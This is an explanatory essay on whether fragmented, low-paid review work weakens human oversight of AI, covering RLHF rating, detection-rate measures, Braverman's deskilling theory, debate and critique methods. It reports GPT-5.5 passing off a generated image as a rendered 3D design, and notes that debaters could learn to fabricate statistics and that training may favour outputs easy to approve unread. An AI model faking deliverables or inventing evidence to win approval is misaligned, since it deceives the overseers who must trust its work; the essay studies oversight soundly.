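# Does deskilling of human reviewers undermine the reliability of AI oversight?

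## Human reviewers in AI oversight and the argument about deskilling

Human oversight of AI means people monitoring what an AI system produces and stepping in when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task, and they judge it by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Much of this work is reading an answer, a report or a piece of code and deciding whether it is good enough. A reviewer is anyone who rates, checks or corrects AI output, whether the system is in training or already in use.

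People who plan how to keep AI systems safe tend to assume that human reviewers are good at their job. According to the deskilling argument, reviewers may end up worse at spotting mistakes if companies cut review into simple, repetitive, badly paid tasks, either because the job never calls for judgement or because an unused skill fades. To test this, it helps to know what reviewers do and how to tell whether they do it well.

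### What reviewers do

Companies use human reviewers when they train a model, when they measure what it can do, and after customers start using it.

The standard example of rating answers for training is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. For each request, a contractor ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The contractors had passed a screening test, worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Any two of them agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, which is close to the rate at which the researchers agreed with each other in an earlier project on summaries.

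Companies still buy this kind of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists jobs that workers on data platforms do for the company, including choosing between answers, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

Developers use the rankings to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human comparisons and use them to train a separate reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In InstructGPT, the gap between two answers' scores determined the predicted probability that a reviewer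 would prefer one to the other. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted probability that the reviewer picks A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). When the reviewer did pick A, training the reward model raises that probability. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 such pairs.

Reviewers therefore never correct the finished model directly. They supply examples, and the reward model extends the pattern to answers that no human will read. If reviewers regularly prefer fluent but wrong answers to correct but awkward ones, the reward model will tend to score fluent mistakes highly. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this concern to everyday use, warning that training can favour outputs that are easy to approve without scrutiny when developers treat a tired user's quick approval as a sign of success. They describe this as a potential feedback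 loop and do not measure it.

RLHF also matters less than it once did. Lambert calls it one piece of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones for teaching models to follow instructions. In academic studies, AI ratings perform about as well as human ratings for comparing answers, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

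Grading outputs to evaluate a model is slower work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. A reviewer reads the client's brief, looks through the input files and compares the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The reviewer has a fixed time to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and gives a rating on a three-point scale with a written justification. The researchers first tried detailed scoring sheets for each project, but these often failed because a design could meet every item on the sheet and still fall short of professional standards.

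The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom redesign that illustrates what such grading takes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of the finished room, but the picture came from an image generator. The 3D model it should have been rendered from was untextured and misshapen. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to catch the fake.

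Reviewers also approve or correct the outputs of AI systems in use. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that marks student tests. Participants received a sample solution and two exercises with 41 answers each, which the system had already marked. They had 20 minutes to find its errors, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a patient does the same kind of job with more at stake.

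### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 answers and 20 of them are seriously wrong. A reviewer who approves everything is right about 980 answers, which is 98% accuracy, but catches no errors. A careful reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 bad answers and wrongly flags 10 good ones makes 14 mistakes, which is 98.6% accuracy. The two reviewers' accuracy is almost the same, even though the careful one catches 80% of the serious errors.

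The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer catches. It is 0% for the reviewer who approves everything and 80% for the careful one. Their accuracy differs much less because only 20 of the 1,000 answers are bad. Accuracy can even rank reviewers in the wrong order. Someone who found the same 16 errors but wrongly flagged 30 good answers would be 96.6% accurate, compared with 98% for the reviewer who approved everything without reading it.

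A high detection rate is not enough by itself, since a reviewer can reach 100% by flagging everything. So one also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) combines the two with signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying how people pick a signal out of noise. Write H for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate and z for the function that turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. Then

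d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell bad answers from good ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer requires before flagging an answer. The careful reviewer has H = 0.80 and F of about 0.01, which gives a d′ of roughly 3.2 and a c of roughly 0.7. The positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approval.

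This separation matters for deskilling because reviewers can get worse in two ways. They can lose sensitivity because they no longer understand the subject, or they can understand it well but stop bothering to object, which is a shift in criterion that more training in the subject would not obviously help. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that two designs of AI assistance can leave people equally accurate while changing how much evidence they demand, and so which errors they make. Expertise in the subject did not protect people from this shift.

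Leaning towards approval is sometimes the right policy. To maximise expected value, a reviewer should flag an answer when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad answer as from a good one, where

β = (good answers ÷ bad answers) × (stake in a good answer ÷ stake in a bad one).

The stake in a good answer is the value of passing it plus the loss from wrongly flagging it. The stake in a bad answer is the value of catching it plus the loss from missing it. In the example, the first ratio, of good answers to bad, is 980/20, or 49. If the stakes are equal, the reviewer should flag an answer only on evidence at least 49 times as likely to come from a bad answer as from a good one. If a bad answer matters 49 times as much, the threshold drops to one. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whose gains and losses go into the formula. A missed error may do a patient or a customer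 great harm and the reviewer none, in which case a reviewer who approves nearly everything is acting sensibly from their own point of view.

Approval rates, like accuracy, are a poor guide to how reliably reviewers catch dangerous actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carries out multi-step tasks on a computer. By default, it asked users for permission before running a command or modifying a file, and over time people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so 97% could be close to the correct figure. Finding out requires showing people commands known to be dangerous and counting how many they stop. In a test of this kind run by Anthropic, testers stopped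 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the developer site Hyrax.

The measure works only if somebody already knows which outputs are wrong. That is usually possible for a dangerous command or a made-up fact, but often not for a comparison between two answers. Lambert notes that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, specialists from the relevant occupation agreed with each other 71% of the time. When experts disagree this often, a reviewer in the minority has not necessarily missed anything.

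### The argument and what would count against it

The deskilling argument has four premises.

1. Oversight needs reviewers with expertise, discretion and attention.
2. Companies organise much review as low-paid, fragmented error correction.
3. That way of organising the work reduces expertise, discretion and attention, and with them the number of errors reviewers catch.
4. The rest of the oversight system does not make up the loss.

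Expertise is the knowledge and practice a person needs to tell a good output from a bad one in a given field. Discretion is the reviewer's authority to interpret the instructions, depart from them, take more time or escalate a case. Attention is the effort a reviewer actually spends on an item, which can be slight even when the reviewer is capable. Fragmented error correction is review that a company has split into small tasks, so that the reviewer fixes or approves items without seeing the whole or knowing its purpose.

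If all four premises hold, oversight catches fewer errors than the people relying on it suppose. Mitchell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer", but they attribute the problem to long exposure to automation, which could deskill a well-paid specialist as easily as a pieceworker. In the argument here, the cause is the design of the job, so evidence for one argument does not necessarily support the other.

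*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) supports the premise about what oversight needs. In Faas and colleagues' summary of the paper, an overseer is effective only with the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (a tired person has less of it) and the intention to do the job properly. This is a conceptual analysis, and experiments could still count against the premise. For example, novices with a good checklist might catch as many planted errors as experts who review however they choose. Experts might also add little because the system already outperforms them, and Sterz and colleagues point out that people build many AI systems to make better decisions than human experts do.

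Figures on pay, task length and job content could settle whether companies organise much review as low-paid, fragmented work. There are clear exceptions. The specialists who graded work for *GDPval* averaged over an hour per comparison, and reviewers for the Remote Labor Index see the whole brief. The premise would be doubtful if such jobs were typical, or if AI ratings had replaced so much of the low-paid work that little now depended on it. It could also be true of rating but not of grading, in which case the conclusion would apply only to rating.

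The causal premise looks the hardest to establish because it requires two links: fragmented work has to reduce the reviewer's expertise, discretion or attention, and that reduction has to lower the detection rate. A study that finds bored reviewers has shown only the first link. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing directly whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently, and recording how often they escalate cases and how good their overrides are. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the output, which would measure the detection rate itself. The best experiment would randomly assign comparable people to fragmented or whole tasks containing the same planted errors. Without random assignment, a poor result might only reflect whom the company hired. If both groups caught the same share of errors,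 the premise would fail, at least for that kind of task.

The deskilling argument would also weaken if reviewers with good jobs missed just as much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents. Most had seven or more years of programming experience, and many worked at a single large technology company. These developers are skilled and have considerable freedom in how they check the agent's work, but they still settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. For instance, they treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Interviews can't measure the share of errors reviewers catch, so we can't conclude that the developers did as badly as low-paid reviewers would have, but the study shows that reviewers can take shortcuts even when they aren't paid by the piece.

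The premise that nothing else makes up for the loss should be tested against the share of errors that every reviewer and safeguard misses. A second reviewer, an audit or an automated check could raise the final detection rate even if the individual reviewer is weak, and evidence that they do would refute the argument even if the other three premises hold. Results so far are mixed. According to Hyrax, an automated classifier in Anthropic's test blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while the human testers had stopped 13.6%. The Center for AI Safety got worse results with an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while human reviewers accepted 6.25%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress from one model to the next, but a client who relied on it would have paid for a lot of unusable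 work.

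## What deskilling means: simplified jobs, lost skills and unrecognised skills

"Deskilling" can mean that a job has become simpler or that a person has become less able. If a company made a chemist follow a checklist and look at nothing else, the job would be simpler at once, but the chemist would still know as much chemistry as before. After ten years of this, the chemist might know less. Sociologists have argued about both kinds of change for fifty years, mostly in response to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974).

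### Braverman's argument

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, pipefitter and steelworker, asked in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) why so many jobs were becoming simple and dull when almost everyone agreed that modern work required more education. He started from the fact that employers hire people for a number of hours rather than an amount of work. How much a worker gets done depends partly on effort, which is hard for a manager to judge if the worker understands the job better. Labour process theory, the field that grew out of the book, studies how employers turn the hours they have paid for into finished work.

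Braverman's main example is Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". As a young gang boss at the Midvale Steel Works, Taylor spent two or three years fighting the machinists' agreement among themselves to produce only about a third of what they could. In 1880 he began experiments on metal cutting that lasted 26 years and included 30,000 to 50,000 recorded tests. The result of a cut depended on a dozen things, including its depth, the shape of the tool and the speed of the machine. Taylor worked out the best combinations and put them on a slide rule. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on the experiments instead of using their own judgement.

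Braverman draws three principles from this. First, managers collect what workers know and turn it into rules. Second, they move planning into a separate office, which Braverman calls the separation of conception from execution. Third, they use the knowledge they have collected to tell each worker what to do, how to do it and how long to take. He thinks managers can treat mental work in the same way, and he devotes a long chapter to office clerks.

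Rating AI answers can fit this pattern. The people who design a rating task decide what counts as a good answer and write the instructions, and reviewers apply them. The separation is more complete in some projects than in others. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT worked from the researchers' instructions but could ask the researchers to clarify them.

Splitting up a job also makes it cheaper. Braverman didn't object to a tinsmith with a large order of funnels cutting out all the pieces before rolling any of them, since the tinsmith still knows how to make a funnel. He objected to employers giving each step to a different person. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician, had explained in 1832 why they do it. Someone who makes a whole pin must be skilled enough for the hardest step, and the employer pays for that level of skill even during the easy steps. If different people do different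 steps, the employer pays for high skill only where the work needs it. By Babbage's figures, a pin factory that employed only all-round craftsmen would have more than doubled its wage bill, even if they had worked as fast as the specialists. American meatpackers later divided the butchering of an animal into more than thirty specialties at twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour.

The same calculation applies to review. Suppose a doctor on $90 an hour takes an hour to check an AI-written medical report, and spends 50 minutes of it comparing names, dates and measurements with the patient's file. If a clerk on $18 an hour takes over those 50 minutes, the clerk costs $15 and the doctor's remaining ten minutes cost another $15. The check now costs $30 instead of $90, and nobody has become less skilled. But Babbage's calculation leaves out the risk that the doctor, who no longer reads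 the measurements and the diagnosis together, will miss a contradiction between them.

Braverman's complaint was that managers and engineers had most of the knowledge, not that the average level of skill in society was falling. He accepted that work as a whole used more science than before, but he compared people who talk about average skill to a statistician who thinks that a man with one foot in a fire and the other in ice water must be comfortable. So if an AI company hired a few brilliant specialists to write guidelines for thousands of reviewers, that would be roughly what he would have expected, rather than evidence against him.

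Braverman seems never to have used the word "deskilling". Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli (2024) mention this in passing in *Tracing the Displacement of Data Work in AI*, and John Bellamy Foster makes the same point in his introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. The word is missing from the book's index and from its chapters on the division of labour and on skill, where readers would most expect it. Braverman wrote about "the destruction of craftsmanship" instead.

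Later writers made "deskilling" the name for the whole theory. The dictionary entry *de-skilling* covers low wages, insecure jobs, alienation, the splitting of tasks and the replacement of craft workers by people with little training. These often go together, but a reviewer could experience any one of them without the others, and it's far from obvious that all of them make people worse at catching errors.

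### What the critics changed

Critics complained that Braverman made workers look passive, and Taylor's own story suggests that workers resisted. When a machinist at Midvale refused to speed up, Taylor laid him off and hired another man, who soon joined the slowdown.

*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) describes how later theorists dealt with this. Andrew Friedman distinguished two ways of managing workers. Under direct control, managers supervise closely and leave workers little discretion. Under responsible autonomy, managers give workers some leeway and hope they will use it to benefit the firm. Friedman thought that workers' resistance and the limits of coercion pushed managers towards responsible autonomy. If he was right, simplifying the job is only one option. A company that checks AI-written contracts might let experienced lawyers use their own judgment because no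 set of rules can cover every contract. Job deskilling should then be most common where outputs are short, uniform and easy to write rules for.

Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers earned bonuses for beating production quotas. The workers had turned this into a game, which they called "making out". They enjoyed beating the quota and outdoing each other, and by playing they went along with the terms that management had set. Burawoy argued that managers rely on consent as well as force. His study suggests that motivation is not a reliable sign of quality in AI oversight, because a reviewer could become very good at hitting an hourly target, and take pride in it, without becoming any better at finding errors.

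Shoshana Zuboff, who studied the computerisation of factories and offices, argued that the same technology could either automate work or "informate" it, meaning that it could show people things about their work that they couldn't see before. In her gloomy scenario, the machine takes over judgements that people used to make, and they come to depend on it. In her hopeful one, managers recognise that people need new skills to use the new information. For example, an AI system that drafts insurance decisions could show the reviewer which documents it relied on and where they conflict, or only two buttons marked "approve" and "reject". Qin and Cheon cite a study by Holm and Lorenz which found, consistent with the gloomy scenario, that AI that gives workers orders reduced their autonomy at every skill level.

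Barley, in *Technology, Power, and the Social Organization of Work*, argues more generally that deskilling theory and its main rival, the sociology of automation, each tend to see technology as either a physical object or a social one, and so miss many of its subtler effects. In AI review, this means that we can learn little about a reviewer's job just from knowing which model a company has bought. We'd also need to know what reviewers see on screen and what their managers allow them to do.

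*Marx, Machines, and Skill* (1990) suggests that the deskilling thesis may generalise from some short-term trends to a long-term law. Foster replies to such critics that new skills for some workers are irrelevant, because the question is whether most people end up in less skilled jobs. *Defending Marx and Braverman* attributes Braverman's fading influence to events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union rather than to any fault in his ideas. Those events may explain why sociologists stopped reading him, but they aren't evidence of whether he was right about most jobs. Testing that would require counting skilled jobs, and the count depends on who decides which jobs are skilled.

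Braverman himself gives a good example of the problem. In the 1930s Alba Edwards, an official at the US Census Bureau, moved workers who tended machines out of the general category of labourers and into a new class of "operatives". Statisticians treated operatives as semi-skilled, so the American workforce became more skilled on paper as factories installed machines. When trucks replaced horse-drawn wagons, drivers rose from unskilled to semi-skilled, although managing a team of horses is at least as hard as driving a truck. Farm workers counted as unskilled labourers even if they had once run their own farms.

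Feminist scholars have shown that whether a job is called skilled also depends on who does it. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli note that employers have historically kept women out of jobs they called skilled. They also credit Cynthia Cockburn with distinguishing the loss of skill from the degradation of work. A job can get worse in pay, status or freedom while the person doing it stays just as capable.

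A job can become more skilled in one respect and less skilled in another. The National Academies' *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999) treats the mental complexity of a job and the demands of dealing with other people as separate dimensions. If a reviewer stops writing explanations to colleagues and spends all day on difficult proofs, the job becomes more mentally complex but requires less skill in dealing with people.

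Aneesh's idea of "skill saturation" comes closest to describing modern data work. In Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli's summary, employers systematise a skill so exhaustively that the results become predictable and workers have hardly any room for creativity. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli see this at an Indian start-up that hires graduates, many of them engineers, to match identical products across shopping websites. The start-up limits personal judgement for fear of biasing the training data. The job may still take practice and care, but workers have mainly lost discretion. That could make their decisions more consistent on ordinary items and worse on unusual items that the rules don't cover.

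### Four things people call deskilling

It helps to ask what a reviewer can do, what the job lets them do, and what the employer recognises and pays for.

Job deskilling occurs when an employer redesigns reviewers' work so that it requires and allows less skill and judgement, however capable the reviewers are. The effect is immediate, and the employer can reverse it by changing the job back. It lowers the detection rate only if finding the errors took the judgement that the employer removed.

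Skill loss is a decline in a person's ability through lack of practice. It develops over time, and changing the job back does not reverse it immediately. It is the most direct threat to a reviewer's sensitivity, and researchers have started to measure it in doctors and programmers. The natural way to test for it is to follow the same people over time and have them work without the machine.

Job deskilling could cause skill loss. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that someone who spends their life on a few simple operations has no occasion to use their understanding, and so loses the habit of using it. He offered no measurements, and much depends on what people do with the rest of their week. For example, a surgeon who reviews AI answers on Saturday mornings still gets plenty of practice at surgery.

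Unformed skill is an ability a person never acquired because a machine does the work that would have taught it. It can hurt review as badly as skill loss does, but testing the same people over time won't reveal it, because a person who never had the ability shows no decline. Researchers would have to compare people who trained before the machine was introduced with people who trained afterwards, and rule out the effects of everything else that changed in between. An employer could also overlook the problem for years while enough older staff remain to catch the hard cases.

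Workers also use skills every day that their employers neither recognise nor pay for. This is unfair, but it does not by itself lower the quality of review, because an expert on a novice's wage catches the same errors until they get frustrated and leave. The risk to oversight comes later, if the company assumes the job needs only the skills in its description and replaces experienced reviewers with beginners.

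Showing that fragmented work makes reviewers catch fewer errors therefore requires evidence that their jobs now need less skill, that they have lost skills, or that they never developed them. Evidence of low pay and low status isn't enough unless something else, such as turnover or effort, links them to missed errors.

### Three cases

A chemist with a PhD reviews AI answers about laboratory procedures, using a form to record whether each answer cites a source, uses the right units and includes a safety warning. One answer meets all three criteria but tells the user to mix two chemicals that produce a toxic gas when combined. The chemist notices the danger at once but has nowhere on the form to report it.

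This is only job deskilling, so a refresher course in chemistry would be useless. The company should add a box to the form and let the chemist use it. But if missing sources and wrong units were the only serious errors in these answers, the form would do no harm, and the company could save money by hiring someone without a PhD.

The doctorate may also be less useful in such a job than it seems. Braverman cites research by Ivar Berg on 125 branches of a New York bank, where the branches with better-educated staff performed worse, judged by staff turnover and accounts lost per teller. Neither measures how many errors staff caught, and Berg also found that education often went with dissatisfaction, which could explain the turnover. Still, when a company advertises its reviewers' degrees, we learn what they are able to do, but we would also need to know how much of it the job lets them do.

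The second reviewer left school at 18 and checks the outlines that an AI system draws around tumours on scans. The reviewer is slow and often wrong at first, but after 20,000 scans can spot a bad outline in seconds.

The reviewer has gained a skill here without anyone losing one. Braverman might not have called it a skill, because he used the word to mean a craft worker's command of the materials and the whole process, and he objected to employers who used it to mean speed at a repetitive operation. For oversight, the detection rate is a better standard than craft mastery, and by that standard this reviewer may well do better than a doctor who rarely looks at outlines.

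The reviewer may also not know whether the AI has outlined a tumour or a harmless cyst. If they never knew how to tell, this is not skill loss. It would be unformed skill only if the AI had taken over work through which people in this job used to learn the difference. Otherwise it is ordinary ignorance, and the company can handle it by sending such questions to somebody else. If the company also describes the job as mundane and pays accordingly, the reviewer has unrecognised skill. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli argue that this is common in data work, where firms rank the people who prepare and check data well below the people who build models.

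The third case is a radiologist who used to search scans for tumours and now only confirms or rejects those that an AI system has marked. The title and salary haven't changed, so the employer still recognises and pays for a skill that the radiologist largely no longer uses, which is the reverse of the outline checker's position.

Job deskilling can limit what a reviewer catches even when nobody's ability has declined. On the first day of the new job, the radiologist can still find tumours as well as ever, but looks only at what the AI has marked. If 100 patients have a tumour and the AI marks 90 of them, the radiologist can throw out false alarms but will miss the other ten tumours, however skilled they are.

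After five years without searching, the radiologist may also have got worse at it. They would then miss tumours they once would have found, even if the hospital gave them back the whole scan. A younger colleague who trained in the same department may never have learned to search. The same change in the job can cause job deskilling, skill loss and unformed skill, in different people and at different times. The remedy for job deskilling is to show the radiologist the full scan, for skill loss it is regular practice without the AI, and for unformed skill it is a training programme in which students search before they see the marks.

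### When cheaper review pays

According to Braverman's theory, employers have good reason to simplify jobs because it saves money and makes workers easier to control, but we can't infer from either benefit how many errors get through. According to Qin and Cheon, researchers who followed Braverman built up case studies of managers' strategies and workers' resistance. These can help a lot in explaining why a reviewer's job is the way it is, but not in finding out whether the reviewer catches 80% of bad answers or 20%. It's not even clear that Taylor's slide rule led to worse machining, since he had tested thousands of cuts and a machinist who went by feel may often have chosen a worse one.

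One can add errors to Babbage's sum. Let s be the amount an employer saves on each answer by splitting up the review, p the share of answers that are faulty, and L the cost to the employer of each missed error. Write H₁ for the detection rate when one person reviews the whole answer and H₂ for the rate when several people review parts of it. Splitting up the work pays if

s > p × (H₁ − H₂) × L.

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 answers are bad. If whole review catches 16 of them and divided review catches 12, four more errors get through. At $50 each, they cost $200, or 20 cents per answer, so an employer who saves 30 cents per answer by dividing the review still saves money overall. If the errors hurt patients or customers but cost the employer nothing, any saving on review leaves the employer better off.

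The employer would also split up the work if the two detection rates were equal, or if divided review caught more because a checklist kept tired people from skipping steps. So when a company simplifies its review, we can infer that it expects to gain, but not that its reviewers now miss more.

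## What oversight methods and laws expect of a human reviewer

The deskilling argument starts from the premise that oversight needs reviewers with expertise, discretion and attention. Researchers in scalable oversight hope to rely on less expertise. They assume that the AI knows more than the reviewer, and they design methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. European lawmakers, by contrast, have made reviewers' competence a legal requirement.

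### Debate between AI systems

In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is whether a tenant may end a lease early. One copy argues that the tenant may, and quotes clause 12. The other copy replies that clause 12 covers only commercial tenants. The judge might never have found clause 12 in an 80-page lease, but can now read one sentence and see which copy is right. Developers can then train the model by rewarding the winner. They hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so honest arguments tend to win.

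A debate judge needs much less knowledge of the subject than someone working alone, but enough to follow an argument about it. Attention matters a great deal, because one exchange in the middle of the transcript may decide the case. Discretion matters less, since in the simplest version the judge only reads and chooses. In the experiments for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific articles and had to rely on the AI's arguments. If one debater misquotes a study, such a judge will find out only if the other debater objects.

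*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people from the research platform Prolific. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the basic version, a judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, to hold the judges' attention.

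Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, but the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer (known as consultancy), and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

So debate can help people who know little about a subject, which counts against a strong version of the premise. But the judges still chose the wrong answer about 42% of the time. The single adviser was also easy to beat. The researchers assigned it each side equally often, so a judge who always believed it would have been right half the time. In real use, an AI system argues for the answer it rates as best and is usually right. Debate would have to beat simply deferring to such a system, which this experiment didn't test.

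A judge's discretion over which cases to decide may matter more in debate than the basic design suggests. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% (these figures include judges from a group experiment). Judges who could pass on cases they were unsure about would therefore be more accurate on the rest. But only 27.6% of the verdicts were that confident, so someone else would have to decide nearly three quarters of the cases.

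The kind of mistakes judges make also matters. Theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Honest arguments can still win more often than not when judges err at random, but if all the judges trust precise-looking statistics, a debater can learn during training to make some up. A company whose thousands of reviewers all skim in the same way could have this problem even if each is right most of the time.

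*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, debate had the highest success rate. Success fell in every game as the AI got stronger. If the same pattern holds for people, a reviewer's loss of skill would also widen the gap and make oversight less likely to succeed.

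### AI-written critiques

In critique, a simpler method than debate, one model writes an answer, the same model or another one lists objections to it, and a human reviewer decides which objections are right before rating the answer. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on summaries and found that the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed.

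Suppose an AI system summarises a medical trial, and the critic objects that the summary leaves out how many patients dropped out. Almost anyone can check whether the number is missing, but judging whether the omission matters takes some expertise, since a few dropouts may be harmless while a large number in one group can ruin the trial. The reviewer also has to consider each objection rather than reject every answer that draws a long list of them, because a critic that finds real flaws will probably also invent some.

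Discretion matters for the flaws that the critic misses. Let k be the share of faulty answers in which the critic points out the fault, v the share of those objections that the reviewer accepts, and u the share of the remaining faults that the reviewer finds alone. The detection rate is then

H = k × v + (1 − k) × u.

If the critic finds 70% of the faults and the reviewer accepts 90% of its objections without checking anything else, the review catches 63% of the faults. If the reviewer also reads the answer independently and finds half of the faults the critic missed, the total rises to 78%. A company that shows reviewers only the list of objections, with buttons to accept or reject each one, loses those 15 percentage points. It would lose nothing if its reviewers were novices who could not have found the missed faults themselves.

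### Splitting hard questions into small ones

Splitting work into smaller parts is the hard case for the deskilling argument, because researchers do it to make judgements more reliable. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described one version in 2018. A person who can't answer a hard question breaks it into easier ones, passes these to AI assistants and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to match the results, and the person uses that model as the assistant for harder questions.

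In this version, the person in charge needs considerable expertise and discretion. They have to know what the answer depends on and be free to ask a further question when a reply looks odd. But the same idea also allows the work to be split up so that each reviewer judges one small question and never sees the rest. That job, as described, looks just like fragmented error correction. If it can work, small tasks are not inherently bad for oversight, and we need to know when a reviewer can safely judge a fragment without seeing the rest.

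Suppose an AI system recommends a drug dose for a patient. One reviewer checks that the dose is within the normal range, a second checks that the patient takes nothing that interacts with the drug, and a third checks how well the patient's kidneys work. Each question is clear, and a careful person could look up the answer. But many drugs have a lower safe dose for patients with poor kidney function. The first reviewer approves a dose that would suit most people, the third correctly reports poor kidney function, and the patient gets too much of the drug even though no reviewer made a mistake.

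The first reviewer lacked context that would have changed the answer. The hospital could show that reviewer the kidney results, or it could have a rule that poor kidney function reopens the question of the dose. Either way, someone who understands the drug must already have seen that kidney function affects the dose. Splitting a decision into smaller questions can therefore reduce the expertise each reviewer needs, but only because someone else has used their expertise to write the questions. Braverman would have recognised this as the separation of conception from execution and disliked it, although the patient may still be safe.

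Even with clear questions and the right context, errors can add up. If an answer depends on 20 fragments and reviewers judge each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of each other, they get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per fragment, the figure is 82%. If a single objection is enough to reject the answer, and reviewers wrongly object to 2% of good fragments, they will also reject about a third of good answers. So even if the task looks easy enough for a bored person to judge 95% of fragments correctly, it may require much more care.

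In debate, AI debaters can argue about which fragment of an argument is wrong, so the human judges only the disputed fragment instead of checking everything. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have worked out theoretical versions in which the judge does much less work than the debaters. The main worry is that a long argument may contain a flaw that even the honest debater can't find, in which case every fragment the judge sees looks fine.

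*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested an automated version of splitting. An AI system broke answers to difficult legal, medical and language questions into separate factual claims and checked each claim by web search, and a model combined the results into a verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. No human took part, so inattentive reviewers can't explain the result. One reason may be that a legal answer can get every fact right and still apply the rule to them incorrectly.

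A cheap microtask can still be a good fragment of a larger review. A reviewer can check whether two invoice numbers match without seeing the whole set of accounts. But dividing work by length or price is risky if the company ignores how the parts depend on each other. For instance, it might give ten people one page each of an AI-written contract and ask whether their page "looks right". The question is vague, and none of them can see that page 2 allows 30 days' notice while page 9 requires 60, so all ten could approve a contract that contradicts itself.

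To find out which kind of fragment it has, a company that plants errors should include contradictions between different parts. It should also let reviewers answer "I can't tell from this". Even reviewers who judge only fragments need that much discretion, because otherwise they would have to guess.

### What happens when people defer to the AI

A 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues was one source of hope that ordinary people could oversee a stronger AI system. People who consulted a language model while answering hard multiple-choice questions scored higher than either the model alone or unaided people. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

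In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern, with 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones. If cross-examination explained the success, one might have expected longer conversations to go better.

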